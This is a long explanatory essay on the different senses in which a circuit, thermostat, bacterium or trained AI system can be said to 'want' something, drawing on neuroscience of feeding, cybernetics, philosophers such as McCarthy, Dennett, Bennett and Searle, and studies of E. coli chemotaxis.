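# When a simple circuit can be said to want something: from thermostats and sweet taste to trained AI systems

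## What "wanting" can mean

Intentional language describes a system by what it wants, believes, tries to do or intends. People use it mainly for one another, but also for animals, organs, household devices and computer programs. Philosophers have long argued over what makes such a description true. The question is now a practical one for neuroscientists and for researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Both groups can partly inspect the systems they describe, but they still use words like "wants".

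A small circuit in the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord, illustrates the difficulty of saying what counts as wanting. When sugar touches the tongue, nerves carry the signal to a cluster of neurons there, the nucleus of the solitary tract, and the animal licks and swallows. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, a review of brain-imaging research, describes this nucleus as the brain's first relay for taste and as a centre for the reflexes of swallowing and salivation. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats still make the typical mouth movements to a sweet taste after a surgeon cuts their forebrain connections. The circuitry for these movements therefore sits low in the brain.

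Many people would say that this circuit wants sugar. If we already had a diagram of every neuron and connection in it, and knew when each cell fires, it is unclear what "it wants sugar" would add, because the sentence can mean at least five different things.

| Sense | What "it wants X" claims | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Selection or a builder gave the system its form because that form brings X about | A wild cherry "wants" to be eaten: animals that eat the sweet fruit spread the stones |
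| Regulation | The system corrects departures from a set state X | A toilet cistern "wants" to be full: a float opens the valve whenever the water drops |
| Prediction | Assuming a want for X gives good forecasts of the behaviour | A wasp "wants" the jam: anyone who assumes so will expect it back after brushing it away |
| Guidance | A represented outcome X steers the choice of means | A man wants milk, finds the shop shut and tries the petrol station |
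| Feeling | There is felt desire for X | A dieter craves chocolate all through a meeting and never reaches for it |

A claim about function adds the circuit's history to what the anatomist's drawing shows. Two circuits with identical wiring could differ in function if selection had kept one because it got sugar into the animal and the other had arisen by accident last week. A claim about regulation adds very little, since an engineer could work out from the complete drawing whether the circuit measures some quantity and pushes it back when it strays. A claim about prediction adds that someone who ignores the wiring and assumes the circuit wants something will still forecast its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built his theory of the intentional stance on this use of "wanting". A claim about guidance interprets the circuit's parts, because it implies that some state in the circuit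 stands for an outcome. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether even a complete drawing could settle a claim about feeling.

In people these things usually occur together, so one word has been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who desires tea. She typically makes herself a cup, feels an urge if she can't have one yet, enjoys the thought of it and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. The most widely held view is that action is essential, and that an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter without desiring to. Many philosophers therefore add belief, so that the organism must be disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the thing about, which moves the theory towards guidance.

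The amended version still implies that Dennis Stampe's tennis player wants to double-fault. He believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can exclude him because, on their accounts, a desire has the function of bringing about its own satisfaction and a fearful belief does not. (Function here belongs to a mental state, whereas the cherry has a function but no mental states.) Galen Strawson instead ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, and argues that a creature unable to act could still have desires if things could please it. For Timothy Schroeder, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a certain kind of learning, which has the odd result that a creature that can neither move nor feel might have desires. These are rival accounts of what desire is. The five senses of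 "wanting" are only meanings a speaker may have in mind, so one can use them without accepting any of these accounts.

### Agreeing on the facts and differing over the word

If limescale jams a cistern's valve, the cistern no longer refills when the water drops. Its function is still to stay full, because the manufacturer built it to do that, but it no longer regulates its water level. Similarly, a dieter can feel a desire for chocolate and not eat it, so a prediction that she will eat it would be wrong.

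Two people can accept the same facts about the neurons in the brainstem circuit and still disagree about whether it wants sugar. One might say it does because selection shaped it to get sugar swallowed, while the other says it doesn't because nothing in it represents swallowed sugar as an outcome. No further experiment on the circuit would settle this disagreement, but it would end once they each explained what they meant by "wants."

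There is some evidence that even in people, motivation can change while reported emotions stay the same. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers were shown happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more and were willing to pay more for it than after neutral ones. After angry faces, all three measures fell. The volunteers' ratings of their own mood did not change. Because those ratings concerned mood, the result does not show that a person can have a desire without feeling it.

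Two people who agree on what "want" means may still disagree about what a system wants. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If it would go for cheese with olives but never for cheese alone, it is unclear whether it wants cheese. Behaviour in a single maze fits many answers. Similarly, an animal that licks sugar water may want sugar, sweetness or energy. Saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy, helps to tell these apart. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well some formal model fits a system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, draw the milder conclusion that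 the weaknesses of purely behavioural tests are a reason to examine a system's internal states as well.

### Reflexes, seeking and consuming

A reflex is a largely fixed response to a particular stimulus, such as a blink at a puff of air. It does not require any representation of a goal. In *Motivation Explained*, Rolls (2016) tests for more flexible behaviour by asking whether an animal will perform an arbitrary action to get something. If a trainer can teach a rat to raise its tail for food, and could equally have taught it to lower its tail, then no fixed link joins the sight of food to the movement. Rolls reserves the term "motivated behaviour" for cases that pass this test. The test does not distinguish a rat that represents the food as the result of its action from one that has merely learned a habit.

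Eating is hard to place on this scale. In a 1918 paper, the American zoologist Wallace Craig divided such behaviour into two parts. Appetitive behaviour is the flexible seeking of a thing. Consummatory behaviour (from "consummate", and not limited to eating) is the stereotyped act an animal performs on reaching it. In *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, Cheon, Park and colleagues (2025) classify foraging, hunting and approach as appetitive, and biting, chewing and swallowing as consummatory.

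*(Appetitive, Consummatory) ≈ (RL, reflex)*, a forum post, proposes that, in general, animals learn appetitive behaviour from experience of reward, whereas consummatory acts run on innate motor programs in the brainstem. One example is a rat mother fetching a stray pup back to the nest. If an experimenter puts a small barrier in her way, she climbs over it or walks round it, so her approach is appetitive. Picking up the pup may be consummatory, provided that she always does it in the same innate way and doesn't adapt when that way fails.

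The post lists exceptions to its proposal. If there is only one good way to do something, every rat may learn it early, and the learned behavior will look as rigid as an instinct. An animal may also learn when and where to start an innate act without having learned the details of the act itself. Recordings from the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger, also complicate the proposal. Cheon and colleagues cite work in which different neurons there fire one after another throughout an episode of eating, so the two phases may be parts of one longer sequence.

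### Reward, representation and policy

"Reward" has two easily confused meanings. In theories of learning, it is a signal that changes a learner so that whatever preceded the signal becomes more likely. In ordinary speech, it is the thing that produces the signal, such as the biscuit a dog gets for sitting. Rolls uses the word for things, and defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. On his account, sweet taste is a reward from the first encounter, while the sight of a particular food becomes one after the animal has learned what flavour follows. The signal can change a learner that doesn't seek it, or that doesn't even have a state that stands for it, so whether a learner seeks the signal is a separate question of fact.

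A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The man who went out for milk represented the shop as open, but it was closed. This possibility of error separates a representation from a mere effect. The water level in a cistern rises and falls with the supply, but it can't be wrong about it. Guidance requires a representation because an outcome that hasn't happened yet can steer a choice only if something in the system stands for it.

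In AI research, a policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a trained system follows. Arghal and colleagues define it as a probability, π(a | s) = P(Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s), the chance that the system takes action a at time t in situation s. Their system is a language model that moves through a grid of squares, so the situation is its position and the actions are up, down, left and right. The definition describes which actions the system takes but not how it selects them. A table that lists one move for every square could have the same policy as a planner that holds a map of the grid and a marked destination, but only the planner would want to reach the destination in the guidance sense.

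What an animal wants can also differ from what its parts want. When a dieter's mouth waters at chocolate, one might say that her salivary reflex wants her to eat, in the sense of function, while she wants to lose weight, in the sense of guidance. Inferring what she wants from what the reflex wants, or the reverse, requires an argument.

### What depends on the choice of words

In neuroscience, a loose word can hide which process an experiment measured. Kosse, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *A subcortical feeding circuit linking an interoceptive node to jaw movement*, used light to silence a group of neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice. The animals' food intake rose by 1183% during a half-hour test. The percentage is so large partly because well-fed mice eat little to begin with, but the effect is real. A newspaper would report that silencing the cells made the mice want food.

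The follow-up tests are evidence against that summary. The mice took about five times as long to reach a pellet when the light stayed on continuously as when it came on only within three centimetres of the pellet, and they ate about a third as much. They chewed their bedding and the bare cage floor. When given a block of wood instead of food, they spent around 9% of the trial biting it. They also did not learn to prefer having the neurons silenced. Kosse and colleagues conclude that the cells act on the movements of eating, such as biting and chewing, rather than on the search for food. "The mice wanted food" could describe either effect, so it would have hidden this difference.

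A dispute about neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that respond to leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, may have a similar source. Some studies found that these neurons reduce eating, others that they promote seeking but not consumption, and others that they promote both. Cheon and colleagues, who review the dispute and are a party to it, attribute it to conflicting ways of testing seeking and consumption. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* also warns that the amount an animal eats depends on both its readiness to approach food and its pleasure in the taste, which can change independently.

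Some neuroscientists have responded by changing their vocabulary. Joseph LeDoux, who studied how rats react to threats, used to call the brain circuitry involved the fear system. According to Berridge, LeDoux now considers that name a mistake and writes of threat detection and defensive responses, because he thinks science cannot determine whether a rat feels anything when it reacts. Berridge answers that nobody has proof of what another adult human feels either, so it is a double standard to accept people's reports but demand certainty about rats. He keeps the old words but puts them in quotation marks. "Wanting" then means the motivational pull of a thing and "liking" means the pleasure reaction to it, and either can occur without conscious feeling.

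Attributing a goal to an AI system matters mainly for prediction, because it means expecting the system to pursue that goal in situations where nobody has observed it yet. For animals, we can start from biology. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motives in most situations, whereas researchers still disagree about which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model.

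A small result from Arghal and colleagues shows that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what a system wants. In one version of their grid, the language model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach its destination, and it succeeded in every run. This fits a desire to reach the destination and some attraction to keys equally well. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its few wasted moves went towards it. An attraction to keys would explain this, but the prompt had explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may instead have thought it would need the key. One way to test this is to state in the prompt that the grid has no door. The detours should mostly disappear if the model had misjudged the task, but persist if keys attract it.

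## A thermostat and the test of useful prediction

A household thermostat is a useful first case because anyone can find out exactly how it works. Suppose the owner sets the dial to 68°F (20°C). In an older model, the sensor is a strip of two bonded metals, which bends as the air cools because one metal shrinks more than the other. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact closer to the strip or further from it, and the contact's position is the set point. The gap between strip and contact depends on the difference between the room temperature and the set point, so no part has to calculate that difference. When the room is cold enough, the strip touches the contact, which closes the switch and lights the boiler.

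A thermostat that switched at exactly 68 degrees would turn the boiler on and off every few moments, so thermostats turn it on at a lower temperature than they turn it off. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, describes one that closes its switch when the temperature falls to 66 and opens it at 70. Between those limits, the switch stays as it was. If a room at 69 is cooling with the boiler off, the boiler stays off until the room reaches 66, then burns until it reaches 70. At 68, the temperature the thermostat supposedly wants, the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

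The thermostat regulates temperature, and it has a function, since its maker built it to keep rooms at a chosen temperature. Hardly anyone thinks that it feels a desire for warmth. The dispute is about whether it wants the room warm if assuming so predicts its behaviour well.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The idea that such a loop is enough for purpose came from military research during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the present state and a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay that helped found cybernetics,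 the study of control in machines and living things.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and deliberately ignores what is inside the object. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. The paper describes "may be interpreted" as vague. The idea becomes more precise with negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, so that it corrects its own errors.

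On this account, not every machine has a purpose of its own. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at a target or at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have a purpose of its own, because pursuing the target is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and his co-authors also count some acts as purposeful even though they involve no feedback along the way. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that it cannot use sight to correct the strike once it has begun.

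A heating system fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition well, though their essay does not mention thermostats. The difference between the room's temperature and the set point controls the boiler, and the boiler reduces the difference. The thermostat alone does not quite qualify, because it controls the boiler's energy without supplying any, which they class as passive behaviour. Strictly, the purpose belongs to the thermostat and boiler together.

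This account explains a failure that machines and people share. When a machine tracking a moving light overshoots, the error signal turns it back. If each correction overshoots by more than the last, the machine swings more and more widely and misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The account also removes an old worry that a purpose would have to be a future event that causes a present one. The boiler lights because the room is cold now, and the later warmth plays no part in lighting it.

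The account captures wanting in the sense of regulation. It puts the heating system in the same broad class as a cat chasing a mouse, though the essay notes that a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas a simple thermostat waits for the room to get cold. Neither the shared class nor this difference implies that the thermostat has beliefs. A computer scientist made that further claim.

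### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy argues that people can properly say a thermostat has beliefs. He considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something if the words give the same information about the machine as they would about a person, and useful if they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks such descriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for machines whose structure we mostly don't know.

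McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. Nor does he credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs any of this to understand a thermostat, and that he is being partly provocative. He chose the thermostat because it is simple enough for us to see what ascribing beliefs involves.

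He does give one argument that the belief has some reality beyond the particular device. Thermostats may measure temperature with metal strips, electronic sensors or other parts, but the same three beliefs and one goal describe them all.

A fault in his own house shows how it can be useful to describe devices as believing and trying. The upstairs rooms were too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. A plumber told of a false belief would check a sensor first, and one told of a failed attempt would start with the valve.

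McCarthy also takes up the question raised by the brainstem circuit: what could "it wants" add for someone who already has the full wiring diagram? In his version, we have the complete listing of a computer program and could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning belief. But we often can't observe the program's present state directly, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations would give us a general statement about its behaviour, either. If the designer thought in terms of goals and information, describing the program in those terms may also be the quickest way to find a mistake. These are good reasons to talk about beliefs, but they come from the limits of what people can observe and compute, and don't settle whether the program has beliefs.

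### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that once we understand why it works to describe a thing as wanting something, there is nothing more to find out. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Most people can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. If the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and one has to use the physical stance.

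The intentional stance has more steps. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn. Next we work out what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett points out that we do this with each other all day and that it also works on mammals, birds, fish and chess computers. It even works a little on clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician explaining how to protect a water pump once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground.

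If the strategy works on lightning, it may apply to everything. Dennett raises this problem himself with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. Dennett answers that the strategy gains us nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up a belief and a desire to match.

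This answer invites a harder objection. An engineer gains nothing from treating a thermostat as an agent either, since she understands the mechanism. Does the thermostat then have beliefs for the householder but none for the engineer? The same problem arises for people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and who need the intentional stance for us as little as the engineer needs it for the thermostat. It would be odd if their ability to predict us this way meant that we had no beliefs.

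Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see that, they miss the pattern, even though all their predictions are correct. Anyone may choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Dennett concludes that having a belief is just being a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He treats desires the same way.

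In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a pattern real, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. A five-cell arrangement called a glider reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. The rule does not mention gliders, but someone who has noticed them can predict where a glider will be in a thousand steps without calculating any cells. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every element, even if the shorter description contains some errors, and he thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way as gliders.

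McCarthy had used the same toy world in 1979 to imagine robots built out of cells in the grid. The robots would know the grid's rule perfectly, but they still could not compute what their neighbours would do next, because any simulation they ran inside the world would be slower than the world itself. He claimed, without proof, that they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another to compete or cooperate.

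The thermostat is a borderline case on this test. "It wants the room at 68" is shorter than a list of every time the boiler lit, but "the switch closes at 66 and opens at 70" is just as short and more accurate.

### Bennett's objection that there is only one mechanism

Bennett uses this fact to argue that a thermostat has no beliefs, though he counts himself an ally of Dennett's and thinks we can learn something from treating a thermostat as if it had them. His argument runs roughly as follows.

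1. A system with beliefs and desires does what it thinks will bring about what it wants.
2. Physics and chemistry can explain each single movement of such a system by wider and more precise principles. Anyone who explains a movement by a want therefore needs a reason for not using physics instead.
3. The only good reason available is that the intentional explanation groups together pieces of behaviour that have no single mechanism in common.
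4. So an intentional explanation is legitimate only if it covers a class of behaviour that no one mechanistic generalisation covers. Bennett calls this the unity condition.
5. One mechanistic generalisation, about 66 and 70 degrees, covers everything the thermostat does to keep the room warm.
6. So the thermostat does not want the room to be at 68.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Bennett reaches by rejecting the alternatives. One is that some human movements have no physical explanation, which nobody now believes. Another is that we don't know the physics, but this would excuse talk of wants only for lack of anything better. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) adds a further option, that we need no justification because we may look at things however we like. He thinks much of Dennett's writing sounds like this, although Dennett's talk of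 real patterns commits him to something stricter.

An animal that hunts rabbits meets the condition. It may smell the rabbit, hear it or see it, and it may then run, dig, climb or keep still. No one kind of stimulus or movement is common to all these hunts, but each time the animal had evidence that it could do something to get food, and did it. Someone who sees this can predict that the animal will go after the next rabbit, even without knowing how.

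A chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly also looks as though it wants to eat. If we then discovered a simple causal link from the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett expects that thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have wants. Bennett replies that it might, if many different cues led it to make that one movement, because the variety could be entirely in what it senses. But if one kind of cue always sets off one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuition that the creature has wants.

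The unity condition depends on what is in the system, not on what we know about it, so an engineer who discovers that a thermostat has a single mechanism doesn't remove a desire it had the day before.

Philosophers have also used a vending machine as a model of a mind. Ned Block described one that gives a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he called the second state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett rejects even that comparison. The machine never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel; it waits for someone to put one in. It doesn't satisfy the first premise, so the question of how many mechanisms it has doesn't arise. The thermostat gets past this premise because closing the switch does bring about the warmth it supposedly wants.

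A more capable thermostat might light a fire in the grate when the boiler goes out, close an open window, and telephone a neighbour if both the boiler and the chimney are blocked. These acts share no single kind of movement or stimulus, provided the device responds to the window, the boiler and the chimney rather than running through a fixed list whenever the temperature drops to 66 degrees. We can group them by saying that the thermostat does what will get the room warm, and this description helps us predict that it will try something if a windowpane breaks.

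By Bennett's standard, there is a fair case, though not a strong one, for saying that this machine wants the room warm. He treats the condition as a matter of degree. A pattern that draws on thousands of mechanisms meets it easily, while a device with three or four extra rules would get his middling verdict, "permissible but not very good". He also requires that the mechanisms not have come together by chance. If they had, the ones we had seen would give us no reason to expect others. He compares this to a man who hates forty cities for forty separate reasons, when all forty happen to have the same system of local government. We would have no reason to expect him to hate the next city with that system. Evolution can rule out such a coincidence, and so can a designer who put in every mechanism for the same goal. Further predictions are also reasonable if the system can learn new means to the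 goal. The imagined thermostat has a designer, so it meets this requirement even if it never learns anything.

Dennett reaches a similar view of the richer machine through a different argument. He calls the plain thermostat about as degenerate an example as could hold our attention. Its supposed belief about the room is hardly about the room, because the same mechanism could be connected to a water tank to control the water level, or to a train to control its speed. He then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the machine could do fewer other jobs without a rebuild, and its internal states come to be about this room and its heat. Whether a machine meets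 a test of prediction therefore depends a good deal on what is inside it.

The two philosophers therefore disagree mostly about the plain thermostat, and Bennett claims more about it than his argument supports. He shows that the rule about 66 and 70 degrees explains whatever the sentence "it wants the room at 68" explains, and does so better. That doesn't make the sentence false, although he calls it false in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. If "wants" means only that assuming a want yields good forecasts, the sentence is true but of little use. McCarthy's observation that one description fits many kinds of thermostat doesn't make the sentence more useful, because "it turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm" also fits them all and mentions no beliefs.

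### Searle and wanting "as if"

The philosopher John Searle thought this whole way of arguing was mistaken. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listing the three. Searle admired McCarthy's courage, and called the claim his favourite of the exaggerations made about computers.

Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from "as if" intentionality, which he doesn't count as intentionality at all. A thirsty man's desire is intrinsic because he would have it even if nobody ever described him. A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty means that it needs water and looks the way it does when it needs water. She doesn't mean that the grass wants a drink. The number on a thermostat's dial does mean something, but only because people read it that way. Searle argues that if we count "as if" wanting as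 wanting, we lose the difference between things with minds and things without, and would have to say that water running downhill wants to reach the bottom.

The richer thermostat would not persuade Searle that it wants anything. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of them. Similarly, on Searle's view, a machine could light fires and telephone neighbours and might still want nothing.

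Dennett declines to sort systems into those that really have beliefs and those we merely treat as if they did. He thinks the sorting would either go on for ever or be settled by decree. He would rather start from the fact that the strategy works a little even in the worst cases, such as the lightning. He also denies that anything has intentionality of Searle's intrinsic kind. As Bennett reports his view, a machine has "desires" only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal has them only because of what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. Bennett accepts that what an animal wants depends on how it relates to its surroundings, but he is not persuaded that it also depends on evolution, since people described one another's desires well for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection.

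The three philosophers would look for different evidence in the thermostat that telephones the neighbour. Dennett would test it in situations where his description and his rivals' lead to different predictions. He might hide the telephone, leave an electric heater in the room, and see whether someone who assumes that the machine wants warmth predicts its behaviour better than someone who has only read the manual. If the person with the manual did as well every time, he would have little reason to speak of wants. Bennett would also watch what the machine does, but he would then want to know how many separate links between stimulus and movement produce that behaviour. If every act followed from one reading of the thermometer, he would no longer say that the machine wants warmth, however lifelike its behaviour had looked.

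Searle would not think either result settled the matter, because a machine that wants nothing could produce both. He would need evidence that something inside the machine has the brain's power to produce a mind, and he allows that materials other than neurons might have it. Whether the machine has that power is a fact about the machine, but he does not say how anyone could detect it. Bennett suspects that wanting places some limits on how a system gets from input to output, but complains that we learn almost nothing about those limits from the Chinese room.

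## Bacteria that swim towards sugar

We could ask a thermostat's designer what it is for, but nobody designed the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, so a claim that it wants sugar needs some other support. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nerves, but it swims towards water that contains more sugar. Biologists call such movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis, and they understand its machinery in unusual detail.

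### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims by turning several long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell in a fairly straight run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer, even though it does not steer.

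A small difference is enough. Suppose that a bacterium can move only up or down the gradient, swims at 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, and is equally likely to set off either way after a tumble. Its runs last 1.1 seconds on average going up and 0.9 seconds going down. One run each way takes it 22 micrometres up and 18 down, a net gain of 4. Including two tumbles, this takes 2.2 seconds, so the average drift is

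v(drift) = v × (t(up) − t(down)) / (t(up) + t(down) + 2t(tumble)) = 20 × 0.2 / 2.2 ≈ 1.8 micrometres per second.

After a minute the cell is about 110 micrometres closer to the sugar, more than fifty times its own length, although the direction of every run was random. The example is simplified, because real cells swim in three dimensions and a tumble turns them by only 68 degrees on average.

To do this, the bacterium has to detect that the concentration is rising. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested whether cells compare concentrations over time, because the difference between a cell's two ends seemed too small to detect reliably. They calculated that in some gradients that bacteria can follow, the concentrations at the two ends differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, there might be about 60 molecules near each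 end, and that number would vary at random by about eight. Macnab and Koshland moved *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, rapidly from one evenly mixed solution into another, so neither contained a gradient. After a sudden drop in an attractant the cells tumbled more, and after a sudden rise they swam unusually smoothly. In both cases they gradually returned to normal.

The comparison depends on two chemical processes that work at different speeds (Hazelbauer, 2012, *Bacterial Chemotaxis*). Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which drives production of a signal that makes the cell tumble. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA quickly becomes less active, the signal weakens and the run continues. Another enzyme slowly attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its earlier activity. If the concentration then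 falls, the receptors have too many tags for the new conditions, so CheA becomes overactive and the cell tumbles more until a third enzyme removes the surplus. The tags act as the cell's memory because they lag about four seconds behind the concentration.

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that the cell in effect takes the concentration over the last second, subtracts the concentration over the three seconds before that, and responds to the difference. In a steady concentration, however high, the difference is zero and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. Mutants without the enzymes that add and remove the tags still responded to the last second much as normal cells do, but did not compare it with the seconds before.

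It is hard to say that the bacterium wants sugar in the regulation sense. After a disturbance, a thermostat restores a set temperature, but the tags in *E. coli* restore the activity of CheA rather than a set concentration of sugar.

### What Adler's bacteria swam towards

In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria detected the energy they got from a food, which would mean that they swam towards sugar because it nourished them. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969; reprinted in part in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*). He pushed a thin glass tube containing a chemical into a drop of water with *E. coli* in it. After an hour he removed the tube, washed the outside and spread its contents on a plate. The next day he counted the colonies, each of which had grown from a bacterium that had swum into the tube.

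Some good foods did not attract *E. coli*. It can live on glycerol alone, but it did not gather in tubes of glycerol. It swam strongly towards the amino acid serine, but not towards pyruvate, which it makes from serine and readily burns. When Adler added pyruvate to chemicals that did attract the cells, they still came, so pyruvate had not stopped them from responding to attractants.

Some chemicals attracted bacteria that could not use them. Adler tested two mutant strains that lacked three enzymes needed to digest the sugar galactose. In one strain the genes for these enzymes were faulty, and in the other they were missing. Both strains swam strongly towards galactose, which he had purified in case the cells were following traces of glucose. Normal bacteria also swam towards chemicals that resembled their usual attractants but gave them almost no nourishment. Other mutants digested a particular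 attractant normally but did not swim towards it. Adler concluded that digesting a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it, and that the cells have receptors for the chemicals themselves.

If "wants" has its prediction sense, saying that *E. coli* wants food would lead us to expect it to swim towards glycerol and pyruvate, which it does not do. Saying that it wants galactose gives better predictions, but they fail when the cell swims towards a useless chemical of similar shape. We can best predict where it will swim by asking whether a substance will change the state of its receptors, without mentioning wants.

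Some bacteria work differently. Poole, Smith and Armitage, in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, found that *R. sphaeroides* swims towards the amino acid alanine but not towards 2-aminoisobutyrate, a similar molecule that it takes in by the same route but cannot digest. *E. coli* does swim towards 2-aminoisobutyrate, although it can hardly digest it either. Two species that behave much the same in a gradient of alanine may therefore be responding to different things.

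### What the receptors are for

Even if *E. coli* does not detect food as such, its receptors may be there because they led its ancestors to food. Several philosophers have used this kind of claim about function to explain how a state inside an organism can be about something, in theories known as teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives their usual starting point, that a part's function is whatever parts of that type did in the past that caused selection to favour them. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump, because only the pumping kept ancestral animals alive.

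Fred Dretske held that a state, such as a signal, represents what it has the function of indicating. A part can fail at its function, as a jammed cistern does, so a signal can be wrong by occurring when the thing it represents is absent. If a signal were about whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. For example, if crumpled paper blowing down the street made someone think "cat", that thought would be about crumpled paper as well as cats.

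Dretske saw that this left a difficulty, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Oxygen harms these bacteria. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field, which directs the bacteria down into mud with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly.

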